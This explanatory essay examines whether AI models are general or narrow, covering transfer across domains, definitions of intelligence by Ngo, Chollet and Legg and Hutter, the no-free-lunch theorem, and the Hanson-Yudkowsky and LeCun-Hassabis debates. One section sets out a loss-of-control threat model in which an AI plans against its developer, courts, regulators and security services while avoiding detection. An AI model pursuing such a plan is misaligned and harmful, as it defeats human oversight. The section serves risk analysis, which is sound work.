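# General or Narrow: How Far AI Models Transfer Knowledge Across Domains

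## What "general" and "narrow" mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system narrow when it performs one kind of task and general when it performs many. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is a standard example of a narrow system. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts at the time expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo takes in a Go position and outputs a move, and it has no other use. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. A current one can draft a lease, find the fault in a payroll program and explain a blood test without being rebuilt for each task.

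A language model may hold something like a single body of knowledge, so that it can use what it learned from chemistry to answer a question about a patent. Or it may hold many skills that developers trained more or less separately and stored in the same file. Researchers disagree about which is true, and about how soon anyone could build a system that connects what it has learned across many domains. They disagree partly over the evidence and partly because the word "general" conflates three claims that can be true or false independently.

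### Breadth, transfer and connection

Breadth means that a system performs many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general" in this sense, defining general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks and does not specialise in one function or domain. Breadth is easy to check by listing tasks and trying them, but this does not show how the system learned to do them.

Transfer is a change in a model's performance in one domain caused by training in another. It can be positive or negative. For example, training in programming might improve a model's logic or worsen its prose. High scores in both domains do not establish transfer, because they do not show that training in one affected performance in the other. To establish that, researchers have to compare a model that had the extra training with one that did not.

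Connection means that a system joins ideas from distant domains without being prompted to. The system has to do this unprompted because a user who asks how the theory of epidemics applies to computer viruses has already made much of the connection.

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, shows how breadth can exist without transfer. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one learning algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost the same settings throughout. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting each from random values. A program combining the three networks would have modest breadth, but nothing learned from chess would have reached the Go network. The word "general" in the title accurately describes the algorithm but not any of the three trained networks.

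A model can also transfer what it learned between tasks without having a broad range of abilities. For example, scientists can take a model that learned to predict the structure of proteins and adapt it to predict which proteins interact, or where small molecules bind to them, but the model could not write a letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes such models as general-purpose because people can adapt them, so even a careful official definition shifts from breadth towards transfer.

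A model can have breadth and transfer without connection. For example, a model might answer expert questions on both epidemics and computer security, and its training in each subject might have improved it at the other. It could still work through a hundred reports on computer worms without mentioning that an epidemiologist's equations would fit them. A much simpler program could propose connections by scanning journals and listing pairs of articles from distant fields that contain the same equation, even if it couldn't do any work in either field.

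Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, puts connecting ideas near the centre of human thought. He gave the examples of scientists who borrow metaphors from other fields and mathematicians who picture numbers as objects, in a conversation with Filan titled *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He took these to be types of pattern recognition, which would not necessarily require a new network design. If he is right, models may learn to connect ideas as they get better at recognising patterns. He offered this as an intuition, and it needs testing.

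### Training for each task, or generalising to it

AI systems can acquire broad abilities in different ways. Ngo (2020) distinguishes two approaches in *AGI safety from first principles*, a report on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that performs comparably to people on a wide range of tasks). In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each of the many tasks it does well. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no training on them by generalising from previous experience.

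Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which is a powerful and general technology, but people still have to design a specific way to apply it to each task, and work on a better lamp does not produce a telegraph. Ordinary software is similar, because a computer can process any input but someone has to write the instructions for each use. His examples of the generalisation-based approach are GPT-2 and humans. GPT-2, an early language model, learned to predict the next word and then performed other language tasks without further training on them. Evolution and childhood trained humans on tasks quite unlike the jobs they do as adults.

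He treats the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, since where one task ends and another begins is partly a matter of choice. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then faced opponents with other styles of play. We could count these as one task or two, but the step from self-play to playing others is small either way.

Eric Drexler defends the task-based approach in *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On Ngo's reading, Drexler expects the approach to scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo is sceptical, though he thinks that where developers can gather enough data, task-based training may automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He doesn't expect it to work for jobs like a chief executive's, because setting a company's direction, hiring and writing speeches all depend on the industry,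 the firm's culture, its competitors and its governments. Nobody can simulate all of that, and there are too few chief executives to supply the data. A system that did the job well would have to use skills it had learned on other tasks.

The argument depends on the disputable premise that such a job cannot be broken down into tasks for which data are plentiful. If it can, a firm could assemble an artificial executive from parts, and Drexler's picture would still hold.

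### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill from adaptability. Definitions of intelligence tend to combine the two, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". For Chollet, skill is how well a system does at a task. Intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill over a stated range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither could have anticipated, the one that ends up more skilled is, by this definition, more intelligent.

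He looks past skill because developers can "buy" it, either by writing their own knowledge into the system or by adding training data. He gives the example of a lookup table for a video game, which stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations. In a new situation, the system finds the closest stored one and plays its move. With unlimited data, this is enough to master any video game, but almost nothing in the table would be useful for other tasks. Inferring intelligence from skill is fairly safe with people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it, but a machine may have reached the same strength in a different way.

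The definition has met objections. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may be too restrictive, because he tests it with one class of abstract puzzle, and a high score might show little more than aptitude for those puzzles. That seems a better objection to the test than to the definition, which leaves the range of tasks open.

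A third difficulty is how to treat systems that have finished learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines acquisition efficiency as the useful structure a system gains divided by the physical work it dissipates in gaining it. A deployed system that no longer learns gains no structure, so its efficiency is zero, but it would be strange to conclude that it has no intelligence. The paper therefore separately counts the structure a system has already acquired. This matters in practice for language models because developers usually fix a model's internal values before releasing it.

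Ngo's test and Chollet's can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a language model handles an unfamiliar type of contract without further training. By Ngo's criterion, that looks like generalisation. On Chollet's account, one would first have to ask how many similar contracts were in its training text, counting all of them as experience, and whether its developers had anticipated the task. Chollet distinguishes situations new only to the system from those also new to its developers, because developers who know a test in advance can prepare a system for it.

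### How developers train a language model

Deciding between these descriptions takes some knowledge of how training works. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called parameters or weights, whenever the output is wrong. According to Karpathy (2025) in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the standard training stages at the start of 2025 were pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. He names one major addition during that year, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

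In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. For example, it reads the opening words of a lease and assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows. The model must use the same parameters to predict leases, recipes and proofs.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to answer questions by having it imitate example answers. Before this step, a pretrained model may well continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

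In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries answers or actions, and training reinforces those that earn a reward, so it doesn't need example answers. AlphaZero learned entirely this way, by playing against itself for a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A language model's reward may reflect what human judges prefer, or come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Karpathy's term "verifiable rewards" refers to the automatic kind.

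These stages fall at different points on Ngo's spectrum. Pretraining is a single task that spans every domain in the collection, so whatever a model can do with leases straight afterwards comes from generalising from prediction. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is much closer to training for each task, because it trains a model on sets of specific exercises, typically in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Karpathy describes fine-tuning and human feedback as fairly short stages, whereas the runs with verifiable rewards grew long and used computing power that laboratories had first intended for pretraining. A model's strength at programming may therefore come in large part from practice at programming, which would make it a poor guide to the model's performance in a field for which nobody has built exercises.

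The same stage shaped the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained with verifiable rewards spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth to work things out. These strategies are not specific to mathematics and could in principle help with a contract dispute, but only a comparison can show whether they transfer.

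In in-context learning, a trained model picks up a task from the material in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, a clerk might paste in three court filings with summaries in a shorthand used nowhere outside her office, then ask the model to summarize a fourth in the same style. If the model succeeds, it has in some sense learned the shorthand, which complicates the idea that a deployed model has finished learning.

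How impressive such a feat is depends on what the model was trained on. Material is in distribution if it resembles the training data, and out of distribution if it does not. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs in thousands of photographs is working in distribution when it sorts new photographs of the same kind. Chollet calls this local generalisation. He reserves "broad" for systems that cope with unforeseen situations across a category of tasks, such as a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and "extreme" for those that handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The boundary between in and out of distribution is hard to locate for language models, because their training data is so large and outsiders can seldom inspect it. Someone who invents a puzzle cannot easily tell whether the data already contained many like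 it.

### What is at stake in a plan against institutions

Ngo wrote *AGI safety from first principles* because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. Much of that concern is about control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system might cause such a scenario by planning against the institutions able to stop it, such as the company that runs it, courts, banks, regulators and security services. The plan would require knowledge of law, finance, computer security and the psychology of officials, and its parts would constrain one another, since a legal manoeuvre is no use if it alerts the security staff.

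This task is more like the chief executive's job than like Go. Developers have no practice games against a central bank to train a model on, and the historical cases are few and unlike each other. If models are collections of separately trained skills, a model might have most of the skills such a plan requires and still be unable to combine them. Governments could then follow the danger reasonably well by tracking which skills developers train. If learning transfers widely and models make connections unprompted, a model could become able to plan this way without anyone training it to, and tests of the separate skills could miss that ability. A model with many skills that it couldn't connect by itself would still pose a risk, because a person with bad intentions could supply the connections and have the model carry out the steps.

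A general model must also stay on track during long tasks. In the interview with Filan, Ngo mentions three ways to think about generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He suspects that these abilities go together, since memorised rules of thumb fail when tasks vary widely, examples are scarce or the work is long. If they don't, a model could cope with many environments and learn quickly but still lose track of a plan after a week.

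## Whether a learner can be general in principle

Silver and colleagues used one learning algorithm for three board games. Some researchers think mathematics limits how general such an algorithm can be, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a job, owns a home and has borrowed before. These three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant. Suppose also that within each kind, either all applicants repay or none do. A function here is a rule that assigns "repays" or "doesn't repay" to each of the eight kinds, and there are 2^8 = 256 such functions. The lender has seen seven of the kinds, and in those seven the applicants with jobs repaid and the applicants without jobs didn't. Applicants of the eighth kind have a job, a home and an earlier loan.

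Only two of the 256 functions fit what the lender has seen, one in which the eighth kind repays and one in which it doesn't. If the two are equally likely, either guess is right half the time, so a learner that extends the pattern does no better than one that predicts the opposite or guesses at random. The same is true if the lender has seen fewer kinds. After five, eight functions remain, and each unseen kind repays in four of them and doesn't in the other four.

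Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the general form of Wolpert's result, which is that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all yes-or-no classification problems. A related theorem holds that every learner does badly on some task that another learner performs perfectly.

Wolpert's average treats all problems as equally likely. Picking one of the 256 functions at random is like tossing a separate coin for each kind of applicant, so the first seven results don't help predict the eighth. Lenders don't expect borrowers to behave this way. If functions that continue the pattern were nine times as likely as functions that break it at the last case, guessing "repays" would be right 90% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs some assumption about which problems are likely, but it doesn't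 settle whether one assumption could work for most problems people care about.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity is such an assumption. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. Nearly all possible data are complex. Among strings of any given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Data picked uniformly at random from all the possibilities would almost always lack any pattern to learn, but real data compress well. The team used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real collections of images and tables, and could rule out with very high confidence that the labels were random.

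They also looked for the same preference in the networks. They converted tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images by turning each column into a pixel, then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks predicted well although the images had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the larger versions had a stronger bias towards simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random parameters, tended to produce simple sequences.

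This is good evidence that one design can learn many unrelated things, but not that knowledge transfers between them, because the team trained a fresh network on each table, much as AlphaZero's developers did for each game. A bias towards simple solutions also does not enable a network to learn everything simple. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the network design behind current language models, spend a bounded amount of computation on each input. This prevents them from running many short algorithms that would generalise well, and they fail at some simple problems with recursive structure.

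### A score across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built the preference for simplicity into a definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is an agent, which chooses actions. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and the definition includes only environments in which the total never exceeds 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including games, puzzles and markets. K is again Kolmogorov complexity, here the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of V over all environments in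 E.

The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a twenty-bit description. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments, and they justify these particular weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Their example is an intelligence-test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. Like a test that marks 58 wrong, Υ rewards a preference for simple rules.

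The formula gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns nearly all the reward available in chess but almost none elsewhere, and chess counts for little in the score because it is complex. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K. Confirming a value of K requires knowing that no shorter program does the same job. Some shorter programs run forever without producing an answer, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test that approximates Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

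The weighting causes a further problem because an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). An agent could therefore score well with hardly any competence in the rest. Complexity also depends on the programming language. For example, chess is simple in a language with a built-in command for it. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a constant, which matters little for long strings. But K appears in an exponent, so a difference of 50 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a quadrillion. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to propose eight years earlier, is "entirely subjective". *A Decision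 Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula shows that "general" can be defined precisely, as a matter of degree. But the ranking depends on the choice of weights, and mathematics does not determine which weights are right.

### The case that people are specialists

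Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially well, since much of the human brain is set up to process signals from human sense organs. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and say that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, had called AGI "kind of a misnomer" in an earlier talk in Paris because human intelligence is "quite specialized" (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

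Their first evidence is chess. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best player in history, loses to programs that are not hard to write. He seems good at chess only because people compare him with other people. On this view, evolution adapted humans to survive in the physical world, and they feel general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

Carlsen's losses show that human skill at chess has a low limit, but they don't show that people are specialised learners, because specialisation concerns the range of things someone can learn at all. A person who learned forty trades to a middling standard would do worse than a specialist in every one of them and would still be general in the ordinary sense.

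Goldfeder and colleagues then apply the no-free-lunch theorem to definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They argue that no algorithm is best at everything, and that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The theorem can't support their argument, because it averages over problems that nearly all lack patterns. Goldblum and colleagues say it should play no part in such discussions. The argument from finite energy is better, but it assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others. When tasks share structure, the same effort can serve many. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, writing that training on several tasks together can help if the tasks share structure and harm if they compete.

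They class Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible and say that it emphasises ability over adaptability. That seems unfair. The formula ranks agents without requiring any of them to master everything. Quick learners also score higher, because an agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and the reward it earns while learning counts towards its total.

In their view, definitions that stop at the human range fail for a different reason. Such definitions apply the word "general" to something that isn't. But a hospital can be called general without treating horses. The authors expect the objection that this is a dispute about words. They answer that a field's choice of goal matters, and that taking humans as the model of generality leads researchers to try to imitate humans. This is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it doesn't settle how general people are.

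The paper's strongest argument is about performance. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, made dramatic gains by concentrating on that one task. The paper predicts that no system built to fold both proteins and laundry would match it "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by routing different tasks to different parts of one network. That exception matters because a single broad system could contain such parts. AlphaFold also comes from a field with a clear objective and plentiful data, so it is weak evidence about jobs like a chief executive's. The paper proposes combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, which is close to Drexler's proposal.

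They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. Although the paper argues against generality, this goal is very broad, and an SAI would exceed what most people mean by AGI.

Speed also needs qualifying, because earlier practice on similar tasks can make a system quick at a new one. The paper's definition, as stated, does not correct for this experience, although Chollet's, which the paper calls the closest to its own, does. The paper also leaves "utility" undefined, so it does not specify the range of tasks on which to measure speed.

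LeCun's paper, which argues for adaptability, also argues for systems that learn an internal model of how the world changes and use it to plan. It describes language models as a poor route to SAI because they produce text one piece at a time and their errors compound. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a run of 100 pieces would be error-free 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts. This calculation treats every error as permanent, but a model that goes back over its intermediate steps, as Karpathy describes, can correct some of them.

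### General or universal

In December 2025, before the paper appeared, LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, as the news site The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He considered a system general if its architecture could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

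Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans can do neither, because even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, and it can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

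Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weak for a simpler reason: a Turing machine can run any program it is given, but learning means finding the program. A home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine, and it learns nothing by itself. The comparison also fits language models only loosely. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer can take in only a finite length of text, so it isn't a full Turing machine even when it writes out a chain of thought.

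Counting functions doesn't support the case against general learners either. A rule that takes sixty yes-or-no facts as input must cover about 10^18 cases. Storing an arbitrary rule of that kind takes one bit per case, or roughly 144 million gigabytes. Brains can therefore hold only a tiny fraction of such rules, but an SAI would have the same limit. Almost all the rules left out have no pattern, so nobody could learn them from examples, and hardly anyone would want to. The relevant measure is how many of the problems with some structure a learner can handle, and a count of all functions doesn't provide it.

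The invention of chess is better evidence because, as Ngo also argued, people do many things that evolution never trained them to do. LeCun can answer that people do only the things that happen to suit their brains. Both claims could be true, and together they describe a learner that is broad but not universal. The two men disagree less than their language suggests.

They also agreed in January 2026 that current systems fall short of human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis, speaking at Davos, called them "nowhere near" it. They differ more over future progress. On the podcast, LeCun described predictions of AGI within a year or two as delusional and said that language models would not reach AGI. Later in 2026, The Decoder reported that Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years.

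### Content or architecture

A learner might be broad because it has one powerful method or because it has accumulated a great deal of knowledge. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued over this in blog posts from late 2008 and in person in 2011. Their main subject was whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

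Hanson doubted it, because he thought useful tools depend on "thousands of small insights" that a large community accumulates. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson thought a powerful mind would consist mostly of content: facts, skills and habits, each acquired separately. Yudkowsky thought architecture, the design of the system that learns, mattered more. He argued that a better design let humans outcompete species that had existed for millions of years longer.

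*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* restates the issue as a choice between two hypotheses. Both use Yudkowsky's idea of general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", which means finding good solutions in many fields without wasting resources. The compact hypothesis is that a single method does this, and that getting better at prediction in one field reliably helps in others. The ensemble hypothesis is that a general mind is many narrow problem-solvers joined together, and that it has to learn each new field separately.

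The essay cites evidence from the brain on both sides of the question. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. From these findings, the brain looks like an ensemble of specialised parts. But people born blind use the visual part of the brain for reading braille and hearing words, which suggests that the same tissue can learn different skills by one method. All of this evidence is compatible if the brain starts with a fairly general way of learning and ends up with specialised parts.

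Language models have since provided evidence on several of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a database by hand, one logical statement at a time. Hanson thought Cyc was promising and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky proposed replacing its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. After the same change, Deep Blue would play chess as before, but Cyc would be left with a little logic and no knowledge of the world. Language models now far surpass Cyc, and they didn't need its database.

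Hanson's view of computing power held up better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and much of the progress depended on it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that researchers in 2008 could have made a lot of progress with the machines they had if they had known about the transformer, and that running a trained model takes far less power than training it. The first claim can't be tested. The second is true but doesn't make Yudkowsky's guess right, because the models that fitted on a laptop in 2023 were much weaker than the largest ones, and the laptop could not have trained them.

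The evidence on whether AI systems need human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, surpassed the versions of AlphaGo that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a well-designed system can do without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools that make quick progress without it. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information and far more varied situations than Go, did need human games to get started. Language models need human knowledge most of all, since they train on a large share of everything people have written. That favours Hanson, although the models absorb this knowledge by a general method, whereas Cyc's builders had to enter it piece by piece. Some argue that a model must understand in order to predict text, and the models' reliance on human writing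 doesn't settle how much understanding prediction requires.

Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as most technologies do, which would make it easier for systems to share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same design would have trouble sharing, because each would form its own concepts. The designs did converge, as Hanson expected, and researchers now routinely reuse what one network has learned about images or language in another system. In some cases they can merge two models by averaging their parameters. This works when the models share a starting point and early training, but pooling the knowledge of two language models trained independently is much harder. Readers of the debate still disagree about how far the sharing supports Hanson's prediction.

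The prediction most relevant to generality is also the hardest to score. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that on Hanson's view something like GPT-3 should not exist, because developers would have had to train for many domains separately, with no generalisation between them. GPT-3 is one fairly simple network with abilities in many fields, but Yudkowsky did not clearly predict in the debate that a simple network would have them. His closest claim was that an AI as good as a person at biological research would need a whole mind behind it, one able to learn many other jobs. That claim is about the breadth of an AI's abilities, so a complicated design could satisfy it too.

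A compact learner can still produce an ensemble. Goldblum and colleagues mention a near state-of-the-art vision network whose code fits into 280 characters, but what such a network learns takes up millions of parameters. A transformer is also short to describe and enormous once trained. Its short description supports Yudkowsky's belief in a general method, while its size after training supports Hanson's belief in content. We can't tell from either fact whether the trained parameters hold one way of predicting that works across fields or many narrow ones. Experiments on transfer can help to decide, because training in one field should improve performance in others if the compact hypothesis is right, and mostly shouldn't if the ensemble hypothesis is.

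## What predicting text teaches a model

Some researchers have argued that predicting text, the only task in pretraining, could by itself teach a large enough model almost everything people know. They point out that text depends on the processes that produced it. The dose in a hospital note depends on the patient's weight and kidney function, and the verdict in a court report depends on the law and the evidence. A model that captures these dependencies will predict the dose or the verdict better than one that has learned only which words tend to appear together. Training favours any change that improves prediction, so it favours learning about kidneys and law. They conclude that, with enough text and a large enough model, training should teach the model about every process that affected the text.

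### Text and the processes behind it

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". A token is the unit of text that a model predicts, usually a word or part of one. Patel had suggested that a model trained on human writing could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that a good enough model could learn from ordinary people's writing how thoughts and feelings lead to behaviour, then work out what a much wiser person would do, even if no such person exists. In a later interview with Patel, he was more critical of how well models generalise.

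Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) addresses the same supposed ceiling. He argues that predicting a text, as GPTs (OpenAI's family of language models) are trained to do, can take more intelligence than writing it. The internet probably contains a list where each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes. Anyone can write "221, 13, 17" by multiplying 13 by 17, but a model that has seen only "221" has to find the factors. Similarly, a scientist copies her results from her instruments, while a model has to predict them from the rest of the paper. Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs' task is harder than being a human.

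Commenters on the essay objected to the comparison because being human is open-ended too, since cleverer people do better at it, so it is unclear what "harder" means. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that training continues to reward better prediction after a model reaches human ability. This is right, but it concerns what training rewards, not what models learn. In his own example, training rewards a model for factoring the product of two very large primes, which he says GPT obviously won't manage.

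### How much a fact is worth

Developers use cross-entropy loss to measure how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all tokens. The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 4 bits if it gave 1/16, and zero if it was certain of the correct token.

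*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character instead of per token. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task score about 0.7 bits.

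Later improvements barely change the average loss. In Gwern's example, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on the pronoun, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. If someone in a story is alive and the model mistakenly describes them as dead ten sentences later, the mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern therefore thinks the last fractions of a bit require the most intelligence.

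Even such a small saving can affect training, because the same fact comes up many times. Suppose a model doesn't know that the kidneys clear a certain drug. Where a text says so, the model gives the word "kidneys" a probability of 1/16. A model that knew the fact would give it 1/2 and save 3 bits. If the fact matters at one token in ten million, knowing it lowers the average loss by only 0.0000003 bits, too little to notice on a graph. But in 15 trillion tokens of training text, the fact comes up 1.5 million times. Each time, training adjusts the parameters slightly towards it, and the total saving from knowing it is 4.5 million bits.

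Suppose another fact also saves 3 bits each time, but comes up only ten times in the 15 trillion tokens. The total saving is 30 bits. Training still rewards learning the fact, and an ideal learner with unlimited capacity would learn it. But a real model has a fixed number of parameters and a limited training run, so it may never learn a fact that saves so little.

Frequency isn't enough either, because the loss measures only the prediction, not how the model made it. Many of the 1.5 million sentences about the drug may be near-copies of each other. A model could get most of the reduction in loss by memorising a few common phrasings, without connecting the fact to anything else about kidneys. It would then predict similar sentences well but might not infer that the drug is dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

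### When a general method is cheaper

Gwern shared some of these doubts. The argument had always seemed to him too much like a magic trick. He thought that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. After GPT-3, he was persuaded that the approach could work in practice. With 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, GPT-3 could do in-context learning, which Gwern calls meta-learning, or learning to learn, although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

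Gwern thinks models learn general methods because memorising takes up too much space. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, and it learns individual sums sooner. But the internet contains too many sums to store. Beyond some point, the general procedure takes up less space than the memorised sums would, and training shifts towards it. Gwern thinks the same happens with whole tasks. The training text contains so many slightly different tasks that a separate method for each would take up too much space, so a model predicts better with a general method for working out the task from the preceding text.

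Experiments with video games fit this explanation. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but those trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. If Gwern is right, a model learns general methods where it has plentiful, varied data. Where text is sparse, memorising remains easier, so the explanation gives less reason to expect general methods in obscure subjects.

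### Prediction and truth

Better prediction of internet text brings a model closer to the truth only where people tend to write the truth. Suppose a perfect predictor had somehow worked out a cure for motor neurone disease. Given the words "The cure for motor neurone disease is", it would probably continue with "not yet known" or an advertisement for a supplement instead of the cure, because hardly any text on the internet continues with a real cure. Pretending that the words come from a medical textbook of 2050 wouldn't help much, because text that claims to come from 2050 is nearly always fiction or speculation.

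Supervised fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem, because the people who write the example answers don't know the cure either. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what people have written, but only where something can check its answers.

Text also leaves many causes undetermined. Two explanations of why a bank failed may predict the same newspaper reports equally well. An investigator could interview the directors, and a scientist could design an experiment to test rival theories. In pretraining, a model has only the text that people chose to write, and if two explanations fit all of it, more computing power won't show which is right.

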